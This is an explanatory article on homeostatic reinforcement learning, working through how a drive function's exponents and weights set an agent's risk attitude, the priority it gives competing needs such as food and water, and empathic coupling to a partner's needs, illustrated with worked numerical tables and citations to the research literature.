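# The shape of the drive function: how exponents and weights set risk attitude, priority among needs and the price of helping others

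## What a drive function is and how it produces reward

Homeostasis is the process by which a living body keeps quantities such as temperature, blood sugar and water content near the values at which it works well. Homeostatic reinforcement learning is a family of models that applies this idea to learning agents. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a number (the reward) after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring the most reward over time. The designer decides what earns reward. In the homeostatic version, reward comes from changes in the state of the agent's own body, real or simulated. The reward is positive when the body moves towards an ideal state and negative when it moves away.

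To score such movements, the agent needs a drive function, a formula that turns the state of the whole body into one number. The formula has a few exponents and weights, which help determine whether the agent gambles, which need it attends to first and, if the formula includes a second agent's needs, how much it will give up to help that agent.

An agent might have two internal variables, food and water, each with a set point (its ideal value) of 10 units. If the agent has 6 units of food and 7 of water, its deviations (the absolute distances from the set points) are 4 and 3. Both are deficits because the levels are below their set points. An agent with 14 units of food would also have a food deviation of 4, but it would be a surplus.

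The idea that behaviour serves to close such gaps goes back to the psychologist Clark Hull, whose drive-reduction theory of 1943 held that an outcome rewards an animal because it relieves a need. The theory dominated the study of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s but then met contrary evidence. Animals eat and drink before any deficit has appeared. Money motivates people, and a light that predicts food motivates animals, though neither relieves a need. Rats quickly learn to run down an alley for milk they can drink, but not for milk that goes straight into the stomach.

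*A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2011) combined Hull's notion of reward with a learning algorithm. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) developed the theory and used it to answer the old objections. An agent that learns can act on a deficit it predicts, and it can come to value a light that precedes food. To explain the milk result, the theory also assumes that the animal estimates from taste how far a food will relieve its need and computes reward from that estimate, so milk that bypasses the mouth produces no reward.

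### The drive function

With d_i for the deviation of variable i, Keramati and Gutkin's drive function is

D = (d_1^n + d_2^n + … + d_N^n)^(1/m)

Raise each deviation to the inner exponent n, add the results, and take the root given by the outer exponent m. The drive D is zero when every variable sits at its set point and positive everywhere else. A more general version multiplies each term by a need weight a_i, so that a missing unit of water can count for more than a missing unit of food:

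D = (a_1 d_1^n + a_2 d_2^n + … + a_N d_N^n)^(1/m)

In Keramati and Gutkin's version, every weight equals 1. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, also leave out priority weights, arguing that this makes intuitions and theoretical results easier to obtain.

For the agent with deviations of 4 and 3, setting n = m = 2 gives a drive of 5, the straight-line (Euclidean) distance to the set point. Setting n = m = 1 adds the deviations and gives 7. (The 2014 paper mistakenly calls this second case "Euclidean"; the 2011 paper uses the term correctly.) Setting n = 2 and m = 1 adds the squares of the deviations and gives 25. When only one need deviates, the formula reduces to D = d^(n/m), so the drive's shape depends only on the ratio p = n/m, the curvature. The curvature is 1 in the first two settings and 2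 in the third.

A designer can use a different formula. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) requires only that a drive function have its minimum at the set point and rise steadily away from it. Keramati and Gutkin offer one account of where the exponents might come from in animals. They treat drive as a measure of how improbable a bodily state is for the species, with probability proportional to e^(−D). With n = 2 and m = 1, the probability forms a bell curve around the set point, and evolution would have set its shape.

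### One meal, worked through

Reward is the drive before an event minus the drive after it:

r = D_before − D_after

The agent again starts with 6 units of food and 7 of water, with n = m = 2, so its drive is 5. It eats a meal worth 4 units of food, which reduces its food deviation to 0 and leaves its water deviation at 3. Drive falls to 3, so the reward is 2. Other meals from the same starting point give the following results.

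| Food eaten | Food level afterwards | Food deviation | Drive afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 3.61 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 12 | 2 | 3.61 | 1.39 |
| 8 | 14 | 4 | 5.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 16 | 6 | 6.71 | −1.71 |

The 10-unit meal produces a negative reward because it leaves the agent further from its set point than it began. The 6-unit meal overshoots by two units, which reduces its reward, but the reward is still positive because the agent ends up closer to its set point than before. Keramati and Gutkin predict that reward in real animals also rises and then falls as meals get larger, whereas in older models it grows in proportion to meal size.

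Whether a drive function penalizes excess is a design choice. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) distinguishes a drive that measures distance on both sides of the set point from one that measures only deficits, since a sated agent is unlikely to work to make itself hungry again. If the drive of the agent above measured only deficits, every meal of 4 units or more would give the same reward of 2.

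### From reward to a running cost

Over a lifetime, the agent has to compare long sequences of meals, exertions and waits, and reinforcement learning does this by discounting later rewards. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by gamma^t, where the discount factor gamma lies between 0 and 1. At gamma = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of its undiscounted value. The agent looks for the policy (the rule for choosing actions) with the largest discounted total, or the largest expected discounted total where chance plays a part.

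Write D_0 for the drive at the start and D_1, D_2 and so on for the drive after each step. The discounted total G is then

G = (D_0 − D_1) + gamma (D_1 − D_2) + gamma^2 (D_2 − D_3) + …

Every drive after the first appears twice. D_1 comes in once with a minus sign at full weight and once with a plus sign at weight gamma, which leaves −(1 − gamma) D_1. D_2 comes in as −gamma D_2 and +gamma^2 D_2, which leaves −(1 − gamma) gamma D_2. Carrying on in this way, and assuming that drive stays within some bound so that the sum converges, gives

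G = D_0 − (1 − gamma)(D_1 + gamma D_2 + gamma^2 D_3 + …)

Because the agent cannot change D_0 and 1 − gamma is positive, the policy that maximizes discounted reward also minimizes the discounted sum of later drives. Keramati and Gutkin prove this equivalence for paths that end at the set point. Laurencon and colleagues prove it in continuous time, where the logarithm of gamma, a negative number, replaces −(1 − gamma). In their model, the body also runs down when the agent does nothing. Otherwise, an agent could reach its set point once and never need to act again.

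Many simulations stop after a fixed number of steps T, with some need still unmet. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) gives the exact identity for that case. The running sum stops at D_(T−1), and the term −gamma^(T−1) D_T replaces everything after it. This term equals the penalty for staying at drive D_T forever, so the score is the same as if the body stayed in its final state. Because drive is never negative, the identity also implies that no policy can collect more than D_0 in total, however many meals it finds.

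Drive therefore acts as a penalty at every step for the condition of the agent's body. A designer could skip the subtraction and penalise drive directly, and the best policy over an unlimited horizon would be the same. But the choice of reward can still affect how well an agent learns that policy. *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues, 2021) compared the reward definitions used in earlier studies and found that the one based on the difference in drive performed best.

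All of this depends on gamma being less than 1. Suppose an agent has one need, a deficit of 5, and a drive equal to that deficit. It can eat 3 units and then burn 3, which takes drive from 5 to 2 and back to 5, or it can burn first and then eat, which takes drive from 5 to 8 and back to 5. At gamma = 0.9, eating first earns 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.3, and burning first earns −0.3. At gamma = 1, both earn zero, and burning first would still earn zero if drive rose to 50 along the way and nearly killed the agent. This is because the factor 1 − gamma is now zero, so every intermediate drive cancels and only the starting and final drives affect the total. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to a hill walk, in which a walker who counts descents as gains and climbs as equal losses gets the same total by every route between two points.

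They add that the case for discounting holds for any form of it, including hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight on the future falls steeply at first and then more slowly. The same rearrangement supports this as long as the weights keep falling, because each later drive is then multiplied by the drop in weight from one step to the next and subtracted from the discounted sum of rewards. That drop is proportional to the weight itself only when the weights fall by a constant factor. Under hyperbolic discounting, the agent still minimises a weighted sum of later drives, but the weights differ from the ones it applies to reward.

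Since the agent is minimising a sum of drives, the shape of the drive function bears on every choice it makes, even on choices that seem to have little to do with exponents. An example from Keramati and Gutkin's 2011 paper makes the point. An animal notices a cue that predicts cold. The cold will lower its body temperature by L degrees, after which the temperature will return to normal. The animal can shiver in advance and raise its temperature by k degrees, so that the cold leaves it only L − k below its set point. By the identity, the cost of the episode is proportional to

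D(k) + gamma D(L − k)

where D(x) is the drive at a deviation of x. With a curvature of 2 the cost is lowest at k = gamma L/(1 + gamma), a little under half of L; Keramati and Gutkin give half, for gamma close to 1. With a curvature of 1 the cost is k + gamma (L − k), which is lowest at k = 0. That agent sees the cold coming just as clearly and does nothing about it. In this problem, then, anticipation of the kind that embarrassed Hull's theory takes a curvature above 1 as well as an ability to learn.

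### A partner's need, and the choices left to the designer

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, distinguish cognitive empathy, where an agent observes its partner's internal state, from affective empathy, where the agent's own drive includes that state. They model affective empathy as D = D_self + w D_partner, with the coupling weight w set to 0.5. Observation gives the agent more information to act on but doesn't change its drive function, so a partner's starvation affects the agent's reward only if it later affects the agent's own body. With coupling, an agent that hands over a meal and lowers its partner's drive from 4 to 1 receives a reward of 1.5, minus any increase in its own drive from giving the meal away. In Yoshida and Man's simulations, helping appeared only with coupling.

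A designer who adopts this kind of reward has four choices to make. The first is the curvature, which sets how steeply the drive rises as a single need grows, and with it the agent's attitude to risk. The second is how needs compete. The exponents and need weights together determine which need the agent relieves first and whether growing thirst makes food less rewarding, but Keramati and Gutkin's two papers state different conditions on n and m. The third is whether a partner's need enters the formula as a finished drive or as one more deviation alongside the agent's own, and how large w should be. The fourth is how to combine the needs of several partners. An agent that adds up their drives and an agent that responds only to the worst-off partner may give the same unit of food to different partners, or keep it.

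## How curvature sets the attitude to risk

An agent's attitude to risk shows in its choices between options with the same average but different spreads. An agent that is short only of food has the drive D = d^p, where d is the food deficit and p is the curvature, n/m. Suppose it can choose between a certain meal of 2 units and a gamble that gives nothing or 4 units with equal chances. Both average 2 units. An agent that prefers the certain meal is risk averse, one that prefers the gamble is risk seeking, and one that has no preference is risk neutral.

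### Why the choice reverses at a curvature of 1

Keramati and Gutkin list risk aversion among the properties of their drive function. For a single need, the algebra takes two lines. A meal of k units, no larger than the deficit, leaves a deficit of d − k, so the reward is

r(k) = d^p − (d − k)^p

Differentiating once and then again gives

r′(k) = p (d − k)^(p − 1)

r″(k) = −p (p − 1)(d − k)^(p − 2)

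The first derivative is positive for any positive p, so a bigger meal brings more reward until the agent reaches its set point. The second derivative is negative when p is above 1, so reward is concave in the size of the meal and each extra unit of food adds less than the one before. It is zero at p = 1, where every unit adds the same amount, and positive when p is below 1, where reward is convex and each extra unit adds more than the one before.

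Concavity produces risk aversion because the agent maximizes average reward. The average reward of a two-outcome gamble lies on the straight line joining the rewards of the two outcomes, and a concave curve lies above that line between them. The reward of the certain meal is on the curve, so the agent prefers the meal. If the curve is convex, it lies below the line and the agent prefers the gamble. The general result is called Jensen's inequality.

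Suppose the deficit is 4. The certain meal leaves a deficit of 2, and the gamble leaves 4 or 0.

| Curvature p | Drive after the certain meal | Expected drive after the gamble | Certain meal worth as much as the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.68 | 1.41 | 2.41 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 4.00 | 1.48 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 8.00 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 8.00 | 32.00 | 0.83 |

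The agent picks whichever option leaves the lower expected drive, so its choice flips as p passes 1. Drives at different curvatures are on different scales, so the rows are best compared using the last column, which gives the gamble's certainty equivalent, here 4(1 − 2^(−1/p)). At p = 2 the agent would accept 1.17 units for certain in place of a gamble that averages 2. The difference of 0.83 units, which economists call the risk premium, is the expected food it gives up for safety. At p = 0.75 the premium is negative, and the agent would need at least 2.41 certain units to give up the gamble.

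### How hunger changes the agent's caution

The standard measure of risk aversion in economics, the coefficient of absolute risk aversion, is −r″/r′. Substituting the two derivatives leaves

(p − 1)/(d − k)

which is the curvature minus 1, divided by the deficit that remains after the meal. For a small gamble, the risk premium is roughly half the variance times this coefficient. At p = 2, a gamble that adds or removes 1 unit has a premium of about 0.25 units when the remaining deficit is 2, and about 0.05 when it is 10. So the agent grows less cautious as it gets hungrier. But the coefficient stays positive at every deficit while p exceeds 1, and there is no degree of starvation at which the agent starts to gamble.

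The formula also limits how much curvature can explain. An animal with a deficit of 100 units would need a curvature of about 21 before it gave up a tenth of a unit to avoid a swing of 1 unit either way. Laboratory animals choose between amounts of food or water that are small compared with their bodily reserves, so a strong preference for or against risk probably has some other cause.

The reward from a small meal is roughly the slope of the drive times the size of the meal, and that slope rises with the deficit only when p is above 1. An agent that finds a given pellet more rewarding the hungrier it is will therefore also be risk averse, since both depend on the drive's second derivative. Keramati and Gutkin cite an experiment in which rats had to respond more and more times for each successive reward, and hungrier rats kept responding longer. Within this theory, that is indirect evidence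 that p is above 1, at least over the range of hunger in the experiment.

### Gambles at the set point

All of this assumes that the agent stays below its set point. An agent already at its set point refuses an even gamble between gaining and losing x units for any positive p, because either outcome raises its drive from 0 to x^p. If the drive measures only deficits, a gain leaves it at 0 and the expected drive is half of x^p, which is still worse than the drive of 0 the agent keeps by refusing.

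Low curvature makes tiny deviations from the set point matter more. A deviation of 1 gives a drive of 1 at every curvature, but a deviation of 0.01 gives a drive of 0.0001 at p = 2, 0.01 at p = 1 and 0.03 at p = 0.75. Close to the set point, whether an agent with low curvature accepts a gamble can also depend on the size of the stakes. With p = 0.75 and a deficit of 1, it accepts even-chance gambles to win or lose up to about 1.14 units and refuses larger ones, because a win would carry it too far past the set point.

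This matters for the one simulation that Keramati and Gutkin offer in support of risk aversion. On each trial, their agent chooses whether to stay in its current compartment or cross to the other. Both compartments have the same expected payoff, but one is riskier. The agent starts at its set point, and its average energy intake equals its normal expenditure, so its internal state stays close to the set point. It learns to prefer the less risky compartment.

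Keramati and Gutkin explain the simulated preference for a steady income by arguing that frequent small deviations are better than rare drastic ones, which is true only if the curvature p is above 1. A deviation of 1 on every trial gives an average drive of 1 at any curvature. A deviation of 4 on a quarter of trials has the same average size, but its average drive is 4 at p = 2, 1 at p = 1 and 0.71 at p = 0.75. However, an agent that starts at its set point prefers a steady income at any curvature, so the simulation would show the same preference at p = 0.75 as at p = 2. A better test would start the agent in deep deficit and keep the payoffs too small to reach the set point.

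It would also need a control run at p = 1, because learning alone can produce an apparent attitude to risk. Houston and Rosenström (2023), in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging*, describe the "hot stove effect", in which a learner that meets a bad outcome early stops sampling that option and never finds out that it is good on average. They also point out that a simple learning rule gives more weight to recent outcomes, so the order of wins and losses can push even a learner with linear reward towards or away from the gamble.

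### Caution when another need is unmet

The three main papers on the theory disagree about which exponents give risk aversion. Keramati and Gutkin's 2014 paper requires n > m > 1, which makes p greater than 1. Their earlier paper requires m > n > 2, and Yoshida and colleagues require m > n > 1. These last two conditions make p less than 1, so an agent with a single need will seek risk.

A second need partly rescues these conditions. Write s for the remaining food deficit and c for the sum of the other terms, so that D = (s^n + c)^(1/m). Differentiating twice with respect to s shows that the agent is averse to small food gambles when

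(p − 1) s^n + (n − 1) c > 0

The first term is negative when p is below 1, but the second is positive whenever n exceeds 1 and some other need is unmet. With n = 2 and p = 0.75, the condition holds as long as the food deficit is less than twice the water deficit. In the original choice, an agent with a food deficit of 4 and now also a water deficit of 3 chooses the certain meal, because it leaves a drive of 2.62, compared with an expected 2.81 for the gamble. The same agent would gamble if it weren't thirsty. With n = m = 2, the certain meal leaves a drive of 3.61 and the gamble an expected 4, so an agent with the Euclidean drive, which is risk neutral when it is only hungry, also becomes risk averse.

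Risk aversion below the set point in every state therefore requires p above 1 and n of at least 1. The 2014 condition satisfies both.

### Starvation and the energy-budget rule

Foraging research has long given biologists a reason to doubt that caution is always best. In the early 1980s, Thomas Caraco and others drew attention to the variability of food as well as its average. In 1981, David Stephens modelled a small bird in winter that must build up enough energy by dusk to survive the night. The bird can forage in two ways that yield the same on average but differ in variance. With reserves x, an average rate of gain g and time T left before dark, its expected reserves at dusk are x + gT. Under the energy-budget rule, the bird should choose the more variable option if that total is less than it needs for the night, and the steadier option if the total is more.

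Suppose the bird needs 10 units to survive and its final reserves follow a normal distribution. If it expects to reach 8, its chance of surviving is about 2 per cent when the standard deviation is 1 and 31 per cent when it is 4. If it expects to reach 12, the chances are about 98 and 69 per cent. A drive of d^p with p above 1 can't reproduce this switch from the variable option to the steady one, because it favours the steady option in both cases.

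The rule has a poor experimental record, though. Houston and Rosenström cite a 2013 count by Alex Kacelnik and Claire El Mouden of 35 studies that changed animals' energy budgets and offered them variable amounts of food. Only 10 found the predicted switch. But the experimenters' predictions may have missed features of the natural environment to which the animals were adapted.

The order of choices also counts against the rule. Rats, monkeys and people often return to a gamble after a win, and monkeys and people often leave it after a loss. Under the rule, an animal that was already short of its target should keep gambling after a loss, because the loss leaves it even further from the target.

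The rule justifies gambling only when a hungry animal must meet a fixed requirement by a deadline and the safe option will fall short. An animal with several more nights to survive has reason to avoid ending any day with very low reserves. Houston and Rosenström note that the value of energy then rises along a curve of decreasing slope, which favours caution.

Having more than one threshold can lead an animal to prefer intermediate variance. In one experiment, rufous hummingbirds preferred a moderately variable option to both a steadier and a more variable one. Houston and Rosenström illustrate a possible reason with an animal for which survival is worth 5 and survival with immediate reproduction is worth 7. A fixed amount that secures only survival is worth 5. A moderate gamble that always secures survival and allows reproduction half the time is worth 6. A larger gamble that leads to starvation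 half the time and reproduction the other half is worth 3.5. A power-law drive can't produce this pattern if every outcome stays below the set point, because the agent then always prefers less variance or always prefers more.

A species also probably does not have a single attitude to risk. Houston and Rosenström list studies in which pigeons, rats, gorillas, orangutans, capuchins, macaques, humans and Siberian jays preferred an even-chance gamble to receiving its average payoff for certain. Rhesus macaques have repeatedly sought risk in laboratory tasks but were risk averse when they foraged in a large enclosure.

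### Thirsty monkeys and hungry people

Yamada, Tymula and colleagues (2013) directly studied how an internal state changes risk attitude in *Thirst-dependent risk preferences in monkeys identify a primitive form of wealth*. They treated water as the monkeys' wealth and measured how much their bodies held by blood osmolality, the concentration of dissolved particles in the blood, which rises as an animal dries out. The monkeys took greater risks when they had more water, according to *Rhesus Macaques Show St. Petersburg Lottery-Like Behavior* (2013), a summary on the blog Consciousness and how it got to be that way. Salon (2013) contrasted this with an earlier study in which birds took more risks when hungry.

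The monkey result is hard to reconcile with either theory. The coefficient (p − 1)/(d − k) falls as the deficit grows, so with p above 1 a thirsty monkey should be less cautious than a well-watered one. The energy-budget rule also predicts that deprived animals gamble more, if it predicts any change. With p below 1, risk seeking would weaken as thirst grows, which matches the observed direction, but the monkeys would be risk seeking whenever they were below the set point. Yamada and colleagues describe the monkeys' risk preferences as similar to those of humans.

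A formula that would fit better is drive = ln(L/(L − d)), where d is the remaining deficit and L is the lethal deficit. This drive is zero at the set point and rises without limit as d approaches L. Its coefficient of risk aversion is 1/(L − d), so caution increases with deprivation.

*State Dependent Valuation* (Levy, Thavikulwat and Glimcher, 2013) found that food deprivation made people's attitudes to risk more alike. Those who were highly risk averse when sated became moderately so when hungry, and those who had tolerated risk became more averse. A power-law drive predicts that attitudes converge. If people differ in curvature, their risk-aversion coefficients, (p − 1)/(d − k), all shrink towards zero as the deficit grows, whether they start positive or negative. But attitudes should then converge on risk neutrality, and the subjects converged on moderate risk aversion.

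### Reshaping the drive near a survival limit

A designer who wants an agent to gamble when the safe option means death can use a drive that rises steeply at moderate deficits and flattens near the survival limit. One such formula is D = d²/(d² + 36). It is convex up to a deficit of about 3.5 and concave beyond that. Offer this agent the same choice at two levels of hunger:

| Deficit before eating | Drive after 2 units for certain | Expected drive after an even chance of 0 or 4 | Choice |
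|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.15 | Certain meal |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.62 | Gamble |

The repair also reverses the effect of hunger on the value of food. Where the drive flattens, its slope falls, so a small meal brings less reward the closer the agent is to starving. No choice of formula avoids this, because risk seeking over small gambles requires a falling slope.

An agent can also gamble when the curvature is above 1 if large deficits are fatal. Suppose p = 2, the agent has a deficit of 8 in the evening, the night will burn 4 units, and a deficit of 10 is fatal. If it eats a certain meal of 2 units, it reaches a deficit of 10 and dies. If it gambles on 0 or 4 units, it has an even chance of surviving with a deficit of 8. In a simulation that freezes the body at death, the certain meal leads to a permanent drive of 100. The gamble leads to the same outcome half the time and otherwise to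 a drive of 64, from which the agent can recover, so the agent gambles. Without the fatal limit, losing the gamble would leave a deficit of 12 and a drive of 144. The gamble's expected drive would then be 104, compared with 100 for the certain meal, so the agent would take the meal.

This works only if the agent knows about the limit, and an agent that learns by trial and error may never get near it. Keramati and Gutkin simulated 100,000 agents that started 30 units from the set point and moved one unit at a time for 1,500 trials. None went more than 61 units from the set point, because each outward step brought a penalty that discouraged the next. Keramati and Gutkin count this as a strength of the theory, since a real animal can't learn about lethal states by visiting them. But an agent that stays away from the limit would also never learn that gambling helps there. It would need a model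 of the danger or a drive function with the limit built in.

Survival data could in principle supply the shape of the drive function. According to Yoshida and colleagues, Oliver Hulme, Tobias Morville and Boris Gutkin argued in 2019 that the function's properties are compatible with ecological survival-probability curves. Researchers would still have to choose how to convert such a curve into a drive. If S is the probability of survival at a given deficit, drive could be the probability of death, 1 − S, or it could be −ln S. The two are almost equal when death is unlikely, but near the limit of survival they can lead to opposite choices.

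Suppose the chance of survival, S, is 50 per cent at a deficit of 6, 12 per cent at 8 and 2 per cent at 10, and an agent with a deficit of 10 faces the usual choice. The certain meal gives it a 12 per cent chance of survival and the gamble 26 per cent. If drive is 1 − S, the expected drive is 0.88 for the meal and 0.74 for the gamble, so the agent gambles. If drive is −ln S, the values are about 2.1 and 2.3, so the agent takes the meal, even though this gives it less than half the chance of survival. One argument for the logarithm is that adding up −ln S over successive nights gives minus the logarithm of the chance of surviving them all. But that holds for a known sequence of states, not for a gamble, because the average of a logarithm isn't the logarithm of the average. Keramati and Gutkin's interpretation of drive as the improbability of a bodily state also uses a logarithm, so it too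 tends to make the agent cautious.

Measuring the curve is hard too. One study measured how the proportion of honeybees alive after 6 or 24 hours of starvation depended on how much they had eaten beforehand, and used this relationship as a utility function. Houston and Rosenström object that survival without food doesn't measure the evolutionary value of energy, which depends on the environment and, in social insects, on the growth of the colony. An artificial agent has no evolutionary history, but its chance of surviving with a given reserve also depends on how soon it can expect to find more.

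### Does the theory produce loss aversion?

Yoshida and colleagues write that, under a fairly generic choice of parameters, homeostatic agents are loss averse as well as risk averse. They add that the agents' values are nonlinear in a way compatible with prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. In that theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and a loss weighs more than an equal gain. People tend to avoid risk when the outcomes are gains and to seek it when they are losses.

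Yoshida and colleagues do not derive loss aversion, but it is easy to check for using the drive function. Suppose the agent's current state is the reference point, its deficit is 4 and p = 2. Gaining 2 units lowers drive from 16 to 4, a reward of 12, while losing 2 units raises it from 16 to 36, a penalty of 20. The loss weighs 1.67 times as much as the gain, which looks like loss aversion.

The asymmetry fades as the stakes shrink. For a gain or loss of 0.1 units the ratio is 1.03, and it approaches 1 for smaller amounts. In prospect theory the value curve has a kink at the reference point, so even small losses weigh noticeably more than small gains. The drive function is smooth at any deficit above zero, and its asymmetry is the same risk aversion already described. Under the exponents that Yoshida and colleagues specify, a single need has p below 1, so gains weigh more than losses. At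 p = 0.75, the same 2-unit gain reduces drive by 1.15 and the loss raises it by 1.01.

Choices among losses are a clearer test. Suppose an agent with a deficit of 4 and p = 2 must choose between losing 2 units for certain and an even chance of losing 0 or 4. The certain loss gives a drive of 36 and the gamble an expected drive of 40, so the agent accepts the certain loss, whereas prospect theory usually predicts a gamble. Keramati and Gutkin listed different attitudes to risk for gains and losses among the patterns their model did not yet explain.

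The set point is no better as a reference point. With a symmetric drive, a surplus raises the drive as much as an equal deficit does, so nothing above the set point counts as a gain. The flattened drive does make the agent cautious at small deficits and willing to gamble at large ones, but the switch happens at a fixed level of bodily reserves, which doesn't move with what the agent has or expects.

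A designer could impose loss aversion by multiplying every increase in drive by a factor greater than 1 before subtracting it from reward. That would break the equivalence between maximizing reward and minimizing later drives, because rises and falls would no longer combine as they did in the discounted sum. With a factor of 2, an agent whose drive goes up by 3 and comes back down has a net loss of 3 units of reward, even without discounting. It might then refuse an exertion that would have left its body in better condition over time.

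## How exponents and weights rank competing needs

When an agent has only one need, its behaviour depends on the ratio of the two exponents, n/m. When it has two needs, such as hunger and thirst, the inner exponent n and the need weights determine whether it eats or drinks first. The outer exponent m doesn't affect that choice, but it determines whether hunger makes water less rewarding.

### Units come before weights

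Measuring water in decilitres instead of litres makes every water deviation ten times as large. This multiplies the water term in the sum, a d^n, by 10^n, which is 10 at n = 1, 100 at n = 2 and 10,000 at n = 4. The agent may now drink where it used to eat, even though its body has not changed. In general, rescaling a variable by a factor c multiplies its term by c^n, and dividing its need weight by c^n undoes the change.

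A weight of 3 on water therefore means nothing until the designer has put the deviations on a common scale. One way is to divide each deviation by L_i, the deviation at which the agent dies:

D = (a_1 (d_1/L_1)^n + a_2 (d_2/L_2)^n + …)^(1/m)

Each need now runs from 0 at the set point to 1 at death. A weight of 2 on water means being halfway to death from thirst adds twice as much to the sum as being halfway to death from hunger. Some variables require two limits, because a body may tolerate a larger deviation on one side of the set point than on the other.

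The problem remains without weights. Suppose a food deficit of 20 units is fatal and so is a water deficit of 5. With n = 2, an agent halfway to starvation has a food term of 100, while an agent halfway to death from thirst has a water term of 6.25. Hunger therefore counts 16 times as much as thirst, even though both agents are halfway to death.

Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, object to designers setting priorities from outside. They criticize an earlier agent by George Konidaris and Andrew Barto, whose reward used time-dependent coefficients to mark the priority of each drive. They argue that real animals work out their priorities through an internal mechanism, so their own agent should learn its priorities too. But that agent starts out knowing its drive function, the unweighted Euclidean distance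 from its set points, which are 1 and 2 for its two resources. When both stores are empty, the second resource contributes four times as much to the sum of squares as the first. The agent learns where the resources are and how its body responds to them, but the formula and the units already determine how much each shortage matters.

### Weights from the normal range of a variable

Measurements of a healthy body could also supply the weights. The link is Keramati and Gutkin's reading of drive as the improbability of a bodily state, which they measure by its surprise, the negative logarithm of its probability. With n = 2 and m = 1, the probability of a deviation d in one variable is proportional to e^(−a d²). A normal distribution with standard deviation σ is proportional to e^(−d²/(2σ²)). Matching the two gives

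a = 1/(2σ²)

The need weight is half the inverse of the variance, or 1/(2σ²). If one variable usually strays by 1 unit and another by 2, the first gets four times the weight of the second. A change of unit needs no separate correction, because σ changes along with the deviations.

These weights can contradict the ones based on lethal limits. Suppose variable A has a standard deviation of 1 and a lethal deviation of 10, while variable B has a standard deviation of 2 and a lethal deviation of 5. At n = 2, weighting by surprise gives A four times the weight of B, while normalising by the lethal deviation gives B four times the weight of A. They differ because surprise measures how unusual a state is, and an unusual state need not be dangerous. Keramati and Gutkin assume that evolution has confined each species to a restricted set of states, which would tend to make the unusual states the dangerous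 ones. A robot has no such history, so its designer has to decide whether the weights should reflect how unusual a state is or how dangerous it is.

In the published peer reviews of Keramati and Gutkin's 2014 paper, one reviewer objected that n and m are arbitrary parameters that undermine their theory's claim to explain behaviour as optimal. The reviewer identified as the originator of the free energy principle, the theory from which this use of surprise comes. The final paper suggests that evolution sets the exponents and the set point, and that these determine how often members of a species occupy each bodily state. If so, measuring those states could reveal n as well as the weights. For example, at m = 1, the distribution of a variable with n = 4 would have a flatter peak and thinner tails than a bell curve.

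### The inner exponent decides which need comes first

Suppose the units are comparable and the weights are equal. An agent with a hunger of 4 and a thirst of 3 can have either 1 unit of food or 1.5 units of water. The food would leave hunger at 3 and thirst at 3, while the water would leave hunger at 4 and thirst at 1.5.

| Inner exponent n | Sum after the food | Sum after the water | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
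| 1 | 6 | 5.5 | Water |
| 2 | 18 | 18.25 | Food |
| 3 | 54 | 67.4 | Food |
| 4 | 162 | 261.1 | Food |

The agent prefers the lower sum. At n = 1 it takes the water, because 1.5 units is more than 1 and a unit counts the same whichever need is larger. The choice switches to the food at an n of about 1.9, and by n = 4 the agent prefers the food by a wide margin.

For small amounts, the trade-off has a simple form. The benefit of a little food is proportional to the slope of the food term, n a d^(n−1), so a little food is worth

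(a_food/a_water) × (d_food/d_water)^(n−1)

times as much as the same amount of water. With equal weights and deficits of 4 and 3, this exchange rate is 1 at n = 1, 1.33 at n = 2, 2.37 at n = 4 and 13.3 at n = 10.

At n = 1 the exchange rate depends only on the weights, whatever the sizes of the deficits. When n is below 1, the agent attends to the smaller need first. At n = 0.5, a unit of food leaves a sum of 3.46 and a unit of water leaves 3.41, so the agent drinks even though it is hungrier than it is thirsty. Drinking widens the gap between the needs and strengthens the preference for water, so the agent keeps drinking until its thirst is gone.

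With n above 1, an agent that always takes the more rewarding small amount will relieve the larger need until the two are in balance, and then alternate. Balance comes when a little food and a little water are worth the same:

d_water/d_food = (a_food/a_water)^(1/(n−1))

If water has four times the weight of food, the agent keeps its thirst at a quarter of its hunger when n = 2, at half when n = 3 and at about 0.71 when n = 5. The same weight gives water less priority as n rises. A designer who raises n to protect the worst need therefore weakens the effect of every weight, and has to increase the weights to compensate. Alternatively, the designer can multiply the deviation by a factor before raising it to the power n, as dividing by the lethal deviation does. That factor keeps its influence however large n becomes.

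### When only the worst need counts

Set m equal to n and let both grow. Taking the largest deviation, d_max, outside the brackets gives, for equal weights,

D = d_max × (1 + the sum of (d_i/d_max)^n over the other needs)^(1/n)

As n rises, the drive approaches the largest deviation, because any ratio below 1 shrinks towards zero and the outer root brings the whole bracket towards 1, even if several needs tie. With N needs, the drive always lies between d_max and N^(1/n) d_max, so with two needs and n = 10 it exceeds the larger deviation by at most about 7 per cent. For deviations of 4 and 3, the drive is 5 at n = 2, 4.28 at n = 4 and 4.02 at n = 10. A fixed need weight stops affecting the drive in this limit, because a^(1/n) approaches 1.

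If an agent's drive equals its largest deviation, reducing a smaller deviation brings no reward. An agent that is hungrier than it is thirsty gets no reward from drinking, even when water is available and food is not. If hunger and thirst are tied at 3, neither a unit of food nor a unit of water brings a reward on its own. The drive falls only after the agent has taken both, which makes it harder to learn that either one helps.

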